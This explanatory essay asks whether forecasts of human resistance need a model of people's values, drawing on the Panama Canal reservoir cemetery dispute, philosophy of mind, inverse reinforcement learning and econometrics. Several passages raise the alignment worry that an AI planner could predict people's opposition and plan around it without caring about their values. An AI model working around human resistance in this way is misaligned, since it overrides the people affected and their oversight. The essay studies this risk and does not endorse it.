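# Does forecasting human resistance require a model of people's values, or only of their behaviour?

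## What is the difference between forecasting from values and forecasting from behaviour?

Forecasting human resistance means estimating, before a plan goes ahead, whether people will act against it, how many will, and how. Dam builders, tax authorities and armies all do this. The two broad methods are forecasting from behaviour, which means looking up what people did in similar situations and expecting more of the same, and forecasting from values, which means finding out what the people affected care about and working out their likely actions from that. The two methods often give the same answer, but they might differ in the case of a dispute over village cemeteries in Panama.

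### A cemetery in the way of a reservoir

The Panama Canal Authority, the state agency that runs the canal, wants to dam the Río Indio to secure the canal's water supply in droughts. The reservoir would cover 4,600 hectares and displace about 2,000 people from 38 farming communities, according to Mongabay's *In Rio Indio farmers fight Panama Canal reservoir project and displacement* (2026). Eight cemeteries lie in the project area. In July 2026 the government barred new burials in one of them, at El Limón, and let villagers keep using the other seven until January 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Panama* (2026). Before imposing a ban like this, an authority would want to know how the villagers would respond.

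Suppose analysts use records of past grave relocations to forecast whether families will resist a new one. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams across several southern states, investigated more than 69,000 graves from 1933 on and moved over 20,000 of them, by its own account in line with the wishes of the next of kin. In China, local governments have exhumed at least ten million graves in a decade. One village in Henan province moved 1,043 "reportedly without incident", according to the historian Thomas Mullaney's *No Room for the Dead*, in The Chinese Deathscape. The analysts would conclude that most families comply if officials consult them and pay the costs.

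Suppose instead that the analysts go to El Limón and ask what the graves mean to residents. Olegario Cedeño, a farmer, says that the people buried in these cemeteries founded the villages and worked the land that the reservoir will flood. The canal authority has promised to coordinate every transfer with the family and to respect religious beliefs and emotional ties, but that promise only covers how the remains are moved. If the graves matter because they tie a community to its land, moving them carefully does not resolve the objection, and the analysts should expect people to oppose the removal itself, as well as the dam.

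Villagers held a candlelit vigil at the end of July. On 3 August about 300 people protested in front of the Supreme Court in Panama City, where one of their leaders, Maricel Sánchez, said, "They won't get us out, whether we're alive or dead" (News Central TV, *Panamanians Protest Canal Reservoir Plans*, 2026). They asked the court to annul the decree and called the cemeteries sacred places (La Estrella de Panamá, *Son lugares sagrados*, 2026). In November they still rejected the reservoir (Garrido, *Campesinos rechazan nuevo embalse artificial para el canal de Panamá*, 2026). This fits the second forecast better. But it is one case, the dispute is still running, and an analyst with good records of protests against dams, rather than of moved graves, might have made the same forecast.

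Records of past behaviour are also less reliable than they look. In 2012 the city of Zhoukou, in Henan, reported moving 2.46 million bodies to free up farmland. Over the next Spring Festival holiday, families secretly rebuilt many of the tombs. The city's civil affairs bureau put the number at about 100,000, or 7.7% of those removed, according to DBW (2013), while South China Morning Post's *Villagers re-build 1m demolished tombs in Henan* reports that a funeral official in one county estimated about half had been rebuilt. The bureau's percentage implies that about 1.3 million mounds were removed, which is hard to reconcile with 2.46 million bodies. An analyst who recorded every moved grave as a case of compliance would have missed the rebuilding. Records of protest can mislead too. Dawn's *Villagers block road over hurdles to cemetery relocation* (2017) reports that villagers in northern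 Pakistan blocked a road over their ancestors' graves because they were angry that a state agency was delaying the relocation, not because they opposed it.

Inferring people's values is no safer than relying on their behaviour. Chinese state television filmed a villager in Hubei who said an ancestral grave would move "over my dead body", and the broadcaster concluded that the real issue was the level of reimbursement. State television had reasons to prefer that conclusion, though it may have been right. In Cambodia, 58 families of the Phnong minority asked for at least 1,500 buffaloes after a dam flooded some 150 ancestral graves, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Phnong want damages for Sesan flooded graves*. An analyst who had assumed that ancestral graves have no price would have to explain the families' request, although seeking damages for a flooded grave is different from agreeing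 beforehand to sell it.

### The basic terms

A planner is any system, human or artificial, that chooses actions by predicting their consequences, including how people will react. The canal authority is one example. This question matters for AI because a system pursuing a goal may need to predict when people will oppose it. It can predict their opposition without sharing the values behind it.

Resistance here means acting to block or reverse a plan, or refusing to comply with it. Disliking the plan does not count. Sociologists use the word more loosely, but *Conceptualizing Resistance* (Hollander and Einwohner, 2004) reviewed the literature and found core elements common to most uses. Grinnell College's *What is Resistance?* gives these as action and opposition. Scholars disagree about whether resistance must be intentional and whether anyone else must recognise it as resistance. Under the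 definition used here, secretly rebuilding a tomb counts even if no official finds out.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases, such as the share of grave removals that led to a lawsuit. It is the simplest example of a behavioural regularity, which is a stable statistical relation between observable circumstances and what people do that does not include their reasons. A behaviour-only model uses such regularities to predict what people will do, without separately representing what they care about. A value model represents what people care about and derives their actions from that, together with their beliefs and constraints.

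Beliefs and constraints matter as much as values. Alexandrina Muñoz, a farmer, told Mongabay, "We only have our lands. Where shall we go?" She was describing a lack of alternatives, which a good enough offer of land might resolve. Sánchez, rejecting an authority that offers titled replacement land and compensation for crops and lost income, told a crowd that "our life is worth more than money". If Sánchez means this literally, it expresses a moral commitment, a value a person treats as binding rather than as one preference among others. Psychologists call such a value sacred if the person refuses any material trade for it. But slogans from a stage are weak evidence of whether a planner faces a moral commitment or a lack of alternatives, since people who intend to bargain use them too.

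### Between the two ends

Most real forecasts use both values and behaviour. The common types of model range from those that include nothing about people's reasons to those based almost entirely on them.

| Model | What the planner puts in | What that means for the Río Indio cemeteries |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | Counts of past outcomes | The share of earlier grave removals that met with protest |
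| Demographic regression | Age, income, religion, land tenure and the like, with weights fitted to past outcomes | A separate estimate for each of the 38 communities |
| Script | A learned routine for a familiar situation | After a closure notice, families meet, find a lawyer and petition |
| Attitude survey | What people tell an interviewer they favour or oppose | The share who say they would object to moving a relative's remains |
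| Full value model | Values, beliefs and constraints, and a rule that turns them into action | What villagers think they owe the dead, whether they expect protest to work, whether they can afford the bus to the capital |

Planners tend to have plenty of information for the demographic row. For example, the canal authority commissioned the consultancy ERM to produce a detailed socio-economic baseline of the middle Río Indio basin for its resettlement plan (*Actualización de la línea base socioeconómica detallada (LBSD)*, 2025).

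How much does each step along the range add? Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured some of them. They trained a language model to predict how individuals would answer questions on matters such as politics, moral judgement and hate speech, and varied what the model received about each person: nothing, demographic details, some of the person's earlier answers, or a short written description of the person's values. They scored each prediction by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer the person actually chose, so that a confident mistake costs a lot. The usable information in a description *r* of the person is then the drop in the average score:

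information(*r*) = average of −log *p*(answer | question) − average of −log *p*(answer | question, *r*)

People's earlier answers were the most informative, followed by the written value profile. Demographics generally added little, except on political opinions, where party affiliation predicted a great deal. Giving the model both the profile and the demographics generally produced the best results. *ExpertIVS* (2026), which uses language models to simulate individual respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, found demographics largely redundant once the model had a narrative of the person's values. Neither experiment predicted resistance, which requires more of people than ticking a box on a survey. Someone who marches for a cemetery, for example, gives up at least a day's work.

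Scripts can predict behaviour well, though they are neither statistics nor psychology. A driver approaching a crossing can expect a pedestrian to follow the script "wait for the green light, then go" without knowing where the pedestrian is heading. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a predictor on this idea in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. A language model is given a record of someone's moves and writes many short computer programs that might have produced them. The system then weights each program by Bayes' rule, in proportion to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the observed moves, and uses the weighted programs to predict the next move. In a simple grid world, the system predicted people's moves about as well as human observers did. It predicted better than both a neural network that imitated past behaviour and a system that inferred goals and beliefs.

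The method predicted routines well, but the test favoured it because the people were acting out ten routines the researchers had written. Even so, human observers remained much better at anticipating some tasks, including goal-directed ones such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Villagers have no routine for losing their cemetery, because it happens only once. Protest does have routines, though, and the farmers of the Río Indio have been marching and suing for some time.

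### Necessary, more accurate, or worth the cost

People who disagree about value models are often answering different questions. One is whether such a model is *necessary*, or whether enough behavioural data could yield the forecast without representing people's reasons. This question is partly philosophical, and there are serious arguments on each side. Another is whether a value model is *more accurate*. This is an empirical question, answered by comparing particular models on particular cases, and the answer for cemeteries may not hold for elections. A third is whether a value model is *worth building*, which depends on what the extra accuracy would change.

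A value model might be unnecessary in principle and still be the most accurate one available, because the planner has thirty past cases and would need thirty thousand to do without it. It might also be the most accurate and still be a waste of money, if the planner would hold the same public hearing whatever the forecast. Jha and colleagues point out that imitating behaviour takes large amounts of data, while inferring goals and beliefs takes heavy computation for every prediction. For human planners, the expense is mostly fieldwork. The canal authority could send someone to talk to each of the roughly 500 affected families, but a highway agency with thousands of parcels to clear every year probably could not.

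### Values that nobody wrote down

A behaviour-only model doesn't represent people's values separately, but it may still contain information about them. Sorensen and colleagues compared a person's earlier answers with a written profile as descriptions of that person. A language model wrote the profile by reading those same answers and summarising the values that would explain them. The profile kept over 70% of the usable information in the answers, so most of what made the answers predictive could be stated as values, even though the answers contained it only implicitly.

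This makes some results that appear to favour forecasting from behaviour hard to interpret. If a predictor trained on millions of past actions beats an explicit value model, values may not matter much for the task, or the predictor may equally have learned them from the actions. Jha and colleagues note that if beliefs are just dispositions to act, as some philosophers have held, then predicting how a person moves from one decision to the next amounts to inferring the person's beliefs.

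A written profile of people's values still has practical advantages. An analyst can read it, notice errors and correct them, and Sorensen and colleagues found that their predictions changed sensibly when the profile changed. It is much harder to find where a value such as regard for the dead is represented in a large table of past behaviour, or in a network trained on one.

### Two ways for a case to be new

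Every forecast from experience relies on *P*(*Y*|*X*), the probability of what people do (*Y*) given the circumstances a forecaster records (*X*). Statisticians distinguish a change in *X* from a change in the relation between *X* and *Y*, as *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) explains.

In a *shift in situations*, the new case has features outside the range of past cases, but people would respond to any given situation as they would have before. Suppose every grave removal in the canal authority's files involved a village that stayed where it was. On the Río Indio, the villagers have to move as well as the graves. The files contain no case like this, even though the villagers may react exactly as they would have twenty years ago.

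In a *shift in responses*, people respond differently to the same situation. Panama banned open-pit mining in 2023 after mass protests, and Osvaldo Jordán, a biologist who studies the country's dams, hopes the government will give way again. If the villagers concluded from the ban that protest works, they could now protest against an offer they would have accepted in 2022. This is conjecture about these villagers.

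The boundary between the two depends on which variables the forecaster records. If the forecaster adds a column for "recent successful protest", the second example becomes like the first, a new situation to which people respond as they always would have. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* attributes the prevalence of shifts in responses in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) classifies a sudden change in loan policy as a change in the relation between borrowers' data and the outcome, but a lender who recorded the policy would see a new value of *X*. A value model may have an advantage in the protest example because it is supposed to track, among other things, people's beliefs about whether protest works. It has no such advantage if the values themselves change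 and nobody updates the model.

Without precedent, the distinction is no longer well defined. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of a shift in responses breaks down when new cases lie outside the range of the old ones. Past data don't determine *P*(*Y*|*X*) there, so "how people would have responded before" has no fixed value to compare with. They instead pair new cases with old ones, mostly near neighbours, and compare the responses within each pair. This requires responses from the new cases, so it measures a shift only after people have reacted. It also requires someone to choose a measure of distance. El Limón is close to the TVA's reservoirs if the measure uses features such as a public agency, a flood zone and a promise to consult the next of kin. But its nearest neighbour might be a different kind of case, perhaps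 a demolished church, if the measure uses what the graves mean to the people who tend them.

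## Can opposition be predicted in principle without knowing the reasons for it?

A forecaster could try to avoid asking what the graves mean by recording more behaviour. If the records covered every village, every official and every quarrel between them, would knowing people's reasons still improve the forecast?

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines an outsider who observes a group with rules, recording only what its members do, including how they react when someone breaks a rule. Hart grants that the outsider can eventually predict "with a fair measure of success" which acts will meet with hostility or punishment, and can use this knowledge to live in the group without trouble.

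According to Hart, this observer still misses that the members treat the rule as a reason. Someone who has watched a traffic signal long enough knows that cars usually stop when it turns red, just as clouds are usually followed by rain. But drivers treat the red light as a signal *to* stop, and anyone who drives through it gives the others a reason to be angry.

Hart was attacking the theory, held by some jurists, that saying a man has an obligation means predicting that he will suffer if he ignores it. He replied that a man who has bribed the police and the court still has an obligation to report for military service, although nobody will punish him. This is a good objection to the theory, but it doesn't make the observer's forecasts less accurate. An observer who knew how bribes work would correctly predict that the man goes free.

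In *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, Scott Shapiro (2006) distinguishes this observer, a strict behaviourist, from an outsider who describes which rules the members accept without accepting any of those rules. A behaviour-only model is like the behaviourist, and a value model is like the other outsider.

A behaviourist may predict worse when people behave alike for different reasons. Shapiro lists what distinguishes a rule from a mere habit: people criticise those who break it, and nobody thinks the criticism out of place. An observer can record all of that. But Hart says that in any society some people keep the rules because they accept them, and others only because they expect punishment. While the police patrol, the two groups may look the same. If the patrols stop, the people who only feared the police will probably stop complying, and an observer whose records contain no earlier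 break in the patrols cannot tell how many they are. Likewise, if a village let officials move its graves under armed guard, such an observer cannot tell how many villagers complied only out of fear.

Hart's observer fails because he lacks data, and records of earlier lapses in the same place or similar ones would help supply it. The argument therefore does not rule out predicting opposition without knowing the reasons for it.

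### Martians who know only physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined observers with unlimited data as an objection to Daniel Dennett's view that having beliefs and desires is just a matter of being predictable by a certain method. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this method the intentional strategy. The predictor treats someone as a rational agent, works out what they ought to believe and want given their situation, and predicts that they will act accordingly. Nozick's observers are Martians who are so good at physics that they don't need the intentional strategy. They track the particles on Wall Street and predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, without supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, the objection is that people would then be believers relative to other people but not relative to the Martians.

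Dennett answered with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see that all these movements amount to the same order, they have missed a real pattern.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) makes this more precise. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list. For example, a picture of 900 dots might consist of alternating black and white bars with a few errors. "Ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57 and 88" is far shorter than a list of all 900 dots. As the errors multiply, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the full list, and then there is no pattern. By this test, "they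 want the graves to stay where they are" describes a real pattern in the villagers' conduct if that description, together with its exceptions, is shorter than a full list of what they do.

Dennett stipulates that the Martians' forecasts are just as accurate even though they miss the pattern, but the forecasts require vastly more calculation. He imagines a Martian competing at prediction with a human who overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone and learns that someone is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will brake at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision.

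Martians who wanted to predict resistance would also need someone to tell them which movements count as resistance. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* points out that an animal seeks food in many ways, and that no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else. Similarly, a petition, a vigil and a tomb rebuilt at night have no physical feature in common that other acts lack. The villagers in northern Pakistan who blocked a road because they wanted their ancestors' graves moved *sooner* looked much like people blocking one to keep graves in place. Behaviour-only models usually get this help from a person who understood the reasons and labelled the past cases, though nobody remarks on it. A model that predicts lawsuits or days of delay needs less of this help.

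Dennett also claims that the intentional strategy works in unprecedented cases. In his example, the US Secretary of State announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB, and anyone can predict that the President will confer with the Cabinet, that the Secretary will be relieved of his duties during an investigation, and that newspapers will print editorials and then letters about the editorials. He is right about this, but the example supports his claim less than it seems to, because most of these steps are routine in any scandal. A forecaster with records of past scandals could list them without considering what the President wanted.

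Dennett also accepts that the strategy is imprecise. It cannot predict exactly what a trader will buy, and in chess it typically narrows dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. When people contradict or deceive themselves, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want. This could well be true of a family divided over an offer of compensation.

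### One policy, three sets of values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked the reverse question, whether an observer who knew everything a person would do could work out what the person wants.

They describe the person with three objects. A policy *π* gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function *R* assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. A planning procedure *p* turns the reward function into the policy, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. It contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees *π* and wants to recover *p* and *R*.

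Suppose a villager protests whenever the authority orders a grave moved, and otherwise stays at home. A grave that stays in place has a value of 1, and a day lost to protest has a value of −0.1. A grave that has been ordered moved has a 50% chance of staying if the villager protests, and no chance otherwise. Protesting against an order is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. At least three kinds of villager would behave this way.

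| Villager | Order: protest / stay home | No order: protest / stay home | How the villager chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.4 / 0 | 0.9 / 1 | Takes the highest number |
| Anti-rational, with the opposite reward | −0.4 / 0 | −0.9 / −1 | Takes the lowest number |
| No reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Protests if there is an order, whatever the numbers |

The anti-rational villager wants the grave gone but reliably does whatever least helps to remove it. The villager with no reward wants nothing and protests by rote. All three villagers protest on the same days, so watching them for longer would not help us tell them apart. *Any* reward fits any policy, because there is always a planning procedure that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

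Scientists usually deal with surplus hypotheses by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work here. They measure the complexity *K* of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take any pair (*p*, *R*) that yields the policy, including the true one. A few extra lines of code can run *p* on *R*, obtain *π*, and repackage it as a procedure *p*<sub>*π*</sub> that always outputs *π*, together with a reward of zero. So

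*K*(*p*<sub>*π*</sub>, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*

where *c* is the length of the extra code. Since this holds for the simplest pair too, the villager who wants nothing is always within *c* of the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of the procedure and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the anti-rational villager is about as simple as the rational one.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could contrive a language in which the true pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is more complex than these degenerate ones. A realistic account would have to specify every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

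They argue that we can solve this problem by making what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply, such as assumptions about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

Opposition can be predicted in principle without knowing what values lie behind it, so a value model is not logically necessary. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, an observer who knows a person's complete policy can predict that person perfectly. If that observer mistook the rational villager for the anti-rational one, the forecasts would be no less accurate, though the same mistake would be a disaster for anyone trying to help the villagers.

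But the forecaster can predict opposition from a policy only if the policy covers the case at hand. Suppose a court begins to hear challenges to removal orders, and that going to court takes a day and saves the grave 80% of the time. Suing is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the rational villager, who sues. It is worth −0.7 to the anti-rational villager, who chooses the option with the lowest value and so also sues. The forecaster can't predict whether the villager who protests by rote will sue, because the forecaster has no entry for lawsuits in that villager's policy.

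So a forecaster could think the villagers want the opposite of what they do and still predict the lawsuit, given a matching mistake about how they choose. The forecast extends to the new case because the model ties actions to what happens to the grave. A reward function without that tie doesn't help extend the forecast. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the rational agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, so its reward function only lists the policy's actions.

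### What a limited predictor has to work out

No forecaster knows how people would act in every possible situation. If twenty yes-or-no features describe a situation (such as whether the village has to move, whether protest has worked lately, and whether it is harvest time), there are more than a million possible situations. A planner with thirty past cases has seen almost none of them and has to infer how people would act in the rest.

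One argument from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, is that a practical predictor of human plans will probably have to work out their purpose. Simulating people physically takes far too much computation. Matching surface patterns may be enough to predict what someone will do in the next minute, but it is unlikely to predict how the villagers' lawyer will spend two weeks preparing a case, because each step depends on what the lawyer found in earlier ones. The predictor has to do much of the same reasoning, including choosing which lines of thought to pursue. An efficient way to do this is to identify the lawyer's aim and plan towards it.

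This is plausible but not conclusive. People predict one another fairly well with crude models, and a neural network trained on enough behaviour might learn whatever planning it needs without anyone building goals into it. Goals may not even help predict routine behaviour, since the short programs that Jha and colleagues fitted to people's moves did better than goal inference when people were following scripts. A predictor could also get good at planning before it gets good at identifying aims, and it would then forecast competent plans for something the villagers do not want.

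Values can be hard to find even in a perfect predictor. A simulation of every molecule in El Limón would predict the protests. It would include the residents' regard for their dead, but no variable would correspond to that regard, just as no variable corresponds to a tree in a molecular simulation of a forest.

Neural networks are more promising in this respect. Networks trained on images often have a single unit or direction that responds to trees, apparently because "tree" is a compact summary of a lot of detail. Values might be an equally useful summary for a network that predicts people. But what people say about their values may be even more useful, since so much of the data consists of people talking. A network that learned to rely on these statements instead would predict well until it was applied to a village that used slogans as a bargaining position rather than to express its values.

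### Right about the actions, wrong about the person

Inferring people's values from their actions also requires assumptions about how people choose, and these may be wrong. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that best explains what someone did. In 2017 Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans described how this method fails under misspecification, when a model's assumptions are wrong in a way that more data does not fix. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes people know the opening hours will infer that the person wanted a walk. Similarly, an algorithm that assumes people remember their passwords will infer that someone who keeps forgetting one wants to reset it.

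Steinhardt and Evans considered the case of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. They used Alice's choices to infer how much reward Alice attaches to finishing. A fully rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing and slightly reduces the reward. So under a model that assumes rationality plus random noise, each idle day is evidence that Alice doesn't care. After six days, that model implied with high confidence that finishing was worth less to Alice than the effort it required. When Alice then finished, the best explanation under the model was that all the choices had been very noisy, and the estimated reward returned to roughly where it began. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future, never implied with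 high confidence that Alice didn't care. A planner who takes a village's months of silence for consent may be making the same mistake as the first model, treating inaction as evidence that people don't care.

A model can predict behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the reasons for it. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will be right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors about how the person will pursue it might bring its accuracy below 99%. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would then pick the wrong one. This matters for resistance because people comply on most days, and the planner cares most about the day they stop.

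A model with a better explanation may not predict better, and Steinhardt and Evans give language modelling as an example. Linguistic theory suggested that models built on grammatical structure would predict the next word best, but models that treated a sentence as little more than a chain of words did better. Steinhardt and Evans still take seriously the argument that the model with the better explanation should predict better in the end, because it should also get the details right.

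In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether an algorithm could learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They used simulated agents that moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. The researchers trained a neural network to stand in for the agent's planning procedure, then used it to infer the rewards. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they also had to assume either that they knew the true rewards for some tasks or that the agents were close to optimal.

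Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network was a poor substitute for exact planning, and this reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it. The shortfall reflects the limits of 2019 networks more than a flaw in the idea. Better networks would still not remove the need for an extra assumption, because the result establishing that need holds even when the observer knows the policy perfectly.

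*Human irrationality* (2021) shows with an example that biases can also make values easier to infer. A rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever they want on the other side, so an observer can't tell what they want. An optimist takes the risk to reach the reward they value more, so the observer learns which one it is. Similarly, a planner learns more about the values of a family that sues with no real hope of winning than about those of a family that weighs the odds and doesn't sue.

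Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour may depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They think any realistic model of human choice will be misspecified to some degree, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred values. Experiments they cite found that the distortion can be large but shrinks as the model of the person improves.

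They also point out that how much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Understanding a person requires the true reward, but imitating them requires only a reward that reproduces their behaviour, and inferring one can make the imitation more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Forecasting is closer to imitation, so a value model can be useful for forecasting even if it isn't true.

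### Knowing what people value without caring about it

Alignment researchers have two different worries about this. Some expect a sufficiently capable AI system to learn what people value the same way it learns chemistry, because people's values explain so much of what happens on Earth. They worry about what the system will do with this knowledge. If it correctly predicts that villagers will defend a cemetery, it can plan around their resistance, but the accuracy of the prediction does not give it the goal of preserving the cemetery.

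Others worry that the system's model of people will be systematically wrong, as it was for Alice. Steinhardt and Evans stress that an algorithm can easily make wrong inferences when it is trained only to predict actions like those in its data.

These views are compatible. Training corrects errors that often lead to bad predictions, so a capable system should be right about most of what people do, but errors that rarely show up get much less correction. A system could therefore know people's values well enough for everyday purposes, be wrong about when they will refuse to comply, and care about neither their values nor their refusal. Supporters of the first view would answer that a more capable system makes fewer such errors, since it can draw on history, fiction and people's own explanations as well as on their past compliance. Nobody can settle by argument alone how much greater capability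 reduces these errors.

The open question for a planner is how well each kind of model generalises from limited data. "Villagers let officials move graves" and "villagers let officials move graves while soldiers are present, because they are afraid" may fit thirty past cases equally well, but they give different forecasts for a village with no soldiers. Which one to trust depends on which relations stay the same when the planner intervenes (invariance), and on how well such models perform in tests on unfamiliar cases.

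## When does a new situation make past behaviour a poor guide?

Economists have long faced this problem because governments ask them what a tax or subsidy will do before anyone has tried it. In 1947 Tjalling Koopmans complained that some of his colleagues studied the economy as if it were a volcano, ignoring what they knew of people's motives (the economics blog Uneasy Money reproduces the passage). Jacob Marschak, who worked with Koopmans at the Cowles Commission, a research institute then in Chicago, argued in 1953 that how much a forecaster needs to know about motives depends on the policy.

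### How much to know about motives

When a policy stays within past experience, the observed relation between policy and resistance is enough for a forecast. If an authority has closed cemeteries both with and without consulting families, it can look up how often families protested in each case. To forecast resistance to a new policy, forecasters must know something that will stay the same when the policy takes effect, but they don't need a full account of what people want. They often need only some combination of the underlying quantities, which is usually easier to estimate than its parts. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls this Marschak's Maxim.

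Suppose a family goes to the capital to protest if

*qv* − *c* > 0

where *v* is what keeping the grave is worth to the family in dollars, *q* is the chance that protesting saves it, and *c* is the cost of the trip. Where the bus costs $10, 60% of families protest, and where it costs $30, 40% do. The government now plans to charge each protester $20 for a permit, which it has never done before. If the two groups of families are otherwise alike, and if they treat a dollar of permit like a dollar of bus fare, then 40% of the families with the $10 fare will still protest. The forecaster needs to know only how the product *qv* varies between families, and can remain ignorant of both *q* and *v*.

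If the policy were instead a new court that raised the chance of saving a grave to 80%, the forecaster would also have to know how good the families thought their chances were before, because *qv* would double if they had thought 40% but hardly change if they had thought 75%.

Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, discuss how to forecast what happens when colleges that never charged tuition begin to do so. If students weigh tuition as they weigh other costs, their response to those costs predicts their response to tuition. That assumption may not hold for every new charge. A permit fee might offend people in a way that a bus fare does not, and some incentives backfire for this reason.

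Heckman and Vytlacil distinguish three tasks: evaluating a policy already in place, forecasting its effects somewhere else, and predicting the effects of a policy never tried. An analyst could ask whether consulting the next of kin reduced protest in the Tennessee Valley, whether it would do so on the Río Indio, or what would happen if every village got a veto, supposing none ever had. The analyst can answer the first question by experiment with few assumptions about why people protest, but the other two require more assumptions.

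A planner could also try the new policy on a small scale. In *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2023) notes that this is the only way researchers who rely on experiments can evaluate an unprecedented policy. It works less well for resistance, because the other villages would watch the trial and might change their minds about the authority. Heckman (2010) points out that a common form of the invariance assumption excludes such effects, in which one person's outcome depends on what others do. That is a serious omission for protest, because marching with 300 people is very different from marching alone.

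### When people adapt to the plan

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a new policy can itself destroy the relation a forecaster relies on. His main target was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Some economists had concluded that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

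In Lucas's model, a seller who sees the price of a product rise can't tell whether customers want more of that product or all prices are going up. The seller produces somewhat more, in case it is the former. So output rises above its trend only when prices are higher than people expected:

output − trend = *k* × (actual price level − expected price level)

While average inflation is steady, a statistician will find that output is consistently higher when inflation is higher. If the government then raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it, and the extra output disappears.

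The effects of such expectations can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Earlier estimates implicitly assumed that companies would expect the credit to last. By his rough calculation, the credit's effect would be about 4.5 times as large if companies instead expected it to be available for about one year and then absent for about five, because they would rush to use it.

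Something similar could happen with public hearings. Suppose an authority has held hearings only when it was willing to change its plans, and villages that got a hearing rarely protested. An analyst therefore recommends hearings everywhere. Once villagers learn that the authority now holds hearings even when it won't change its plans, a hearing stops giving them a reason to wait before protesting, and hearings no longer predict fewer protests.

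The sellers, companies and villagers in these examples change their behaviour because they expect something different from the government. Their preferences stay the same, even though people often cite Lucas in favour of models based on preferences. A planner who knew the villagers' values perfectly but had an outdated idea of their expectations would make the same mistake as the analyst with the hearings.

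Lucas accepted that the models he criticised were good at short-term forecasting. Forecasters kept them accurate by adjusting them when recent predictions were too high or too low. But this success did not show that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. He thought outsiders could predict how people respond to a rule they understand, but had little hope of predicting how they respond to a series of unexplained decisions. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' response "must take the latter into their confidence". The residents of El Limón may be facing a series of unexplained decisions. Since the burial ban, they have had to guess what the government will do next, so a forecaster has to predict those guesses.

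Grossman argues in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that the critique also applies to the remedy its author proposed, and credits the point to Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon. Grossman proposes modelling how the government chooses its policies as well as how citizens respond.

### What has to stay the same

A behaviour-only model estimates *P*(*a*|*s*), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, from behaviour in past situations. Its forecast for a new situation *s*\* is reliable only if people still respond to each situation as they did before, and if *s*\* lies within the range of past situations or close enough that the forecaster can safely extend the pattern.

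A value model gives each action a score *u*, which depends on features of the action such as its cost and its chance of success:

*u*(*a*, *s*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Here each *x* is a feature and each *w* is the weight people give it. The forecaster estimates the weights from past choices, then computes the probability of each action in the new situation. A common formula for this, the logit, is

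*P*(*a*|*s*\*) = *e*<sup>*u*(*a*, *s*\*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *e*<sup>*u*(*b*, *s*\*)</sup>

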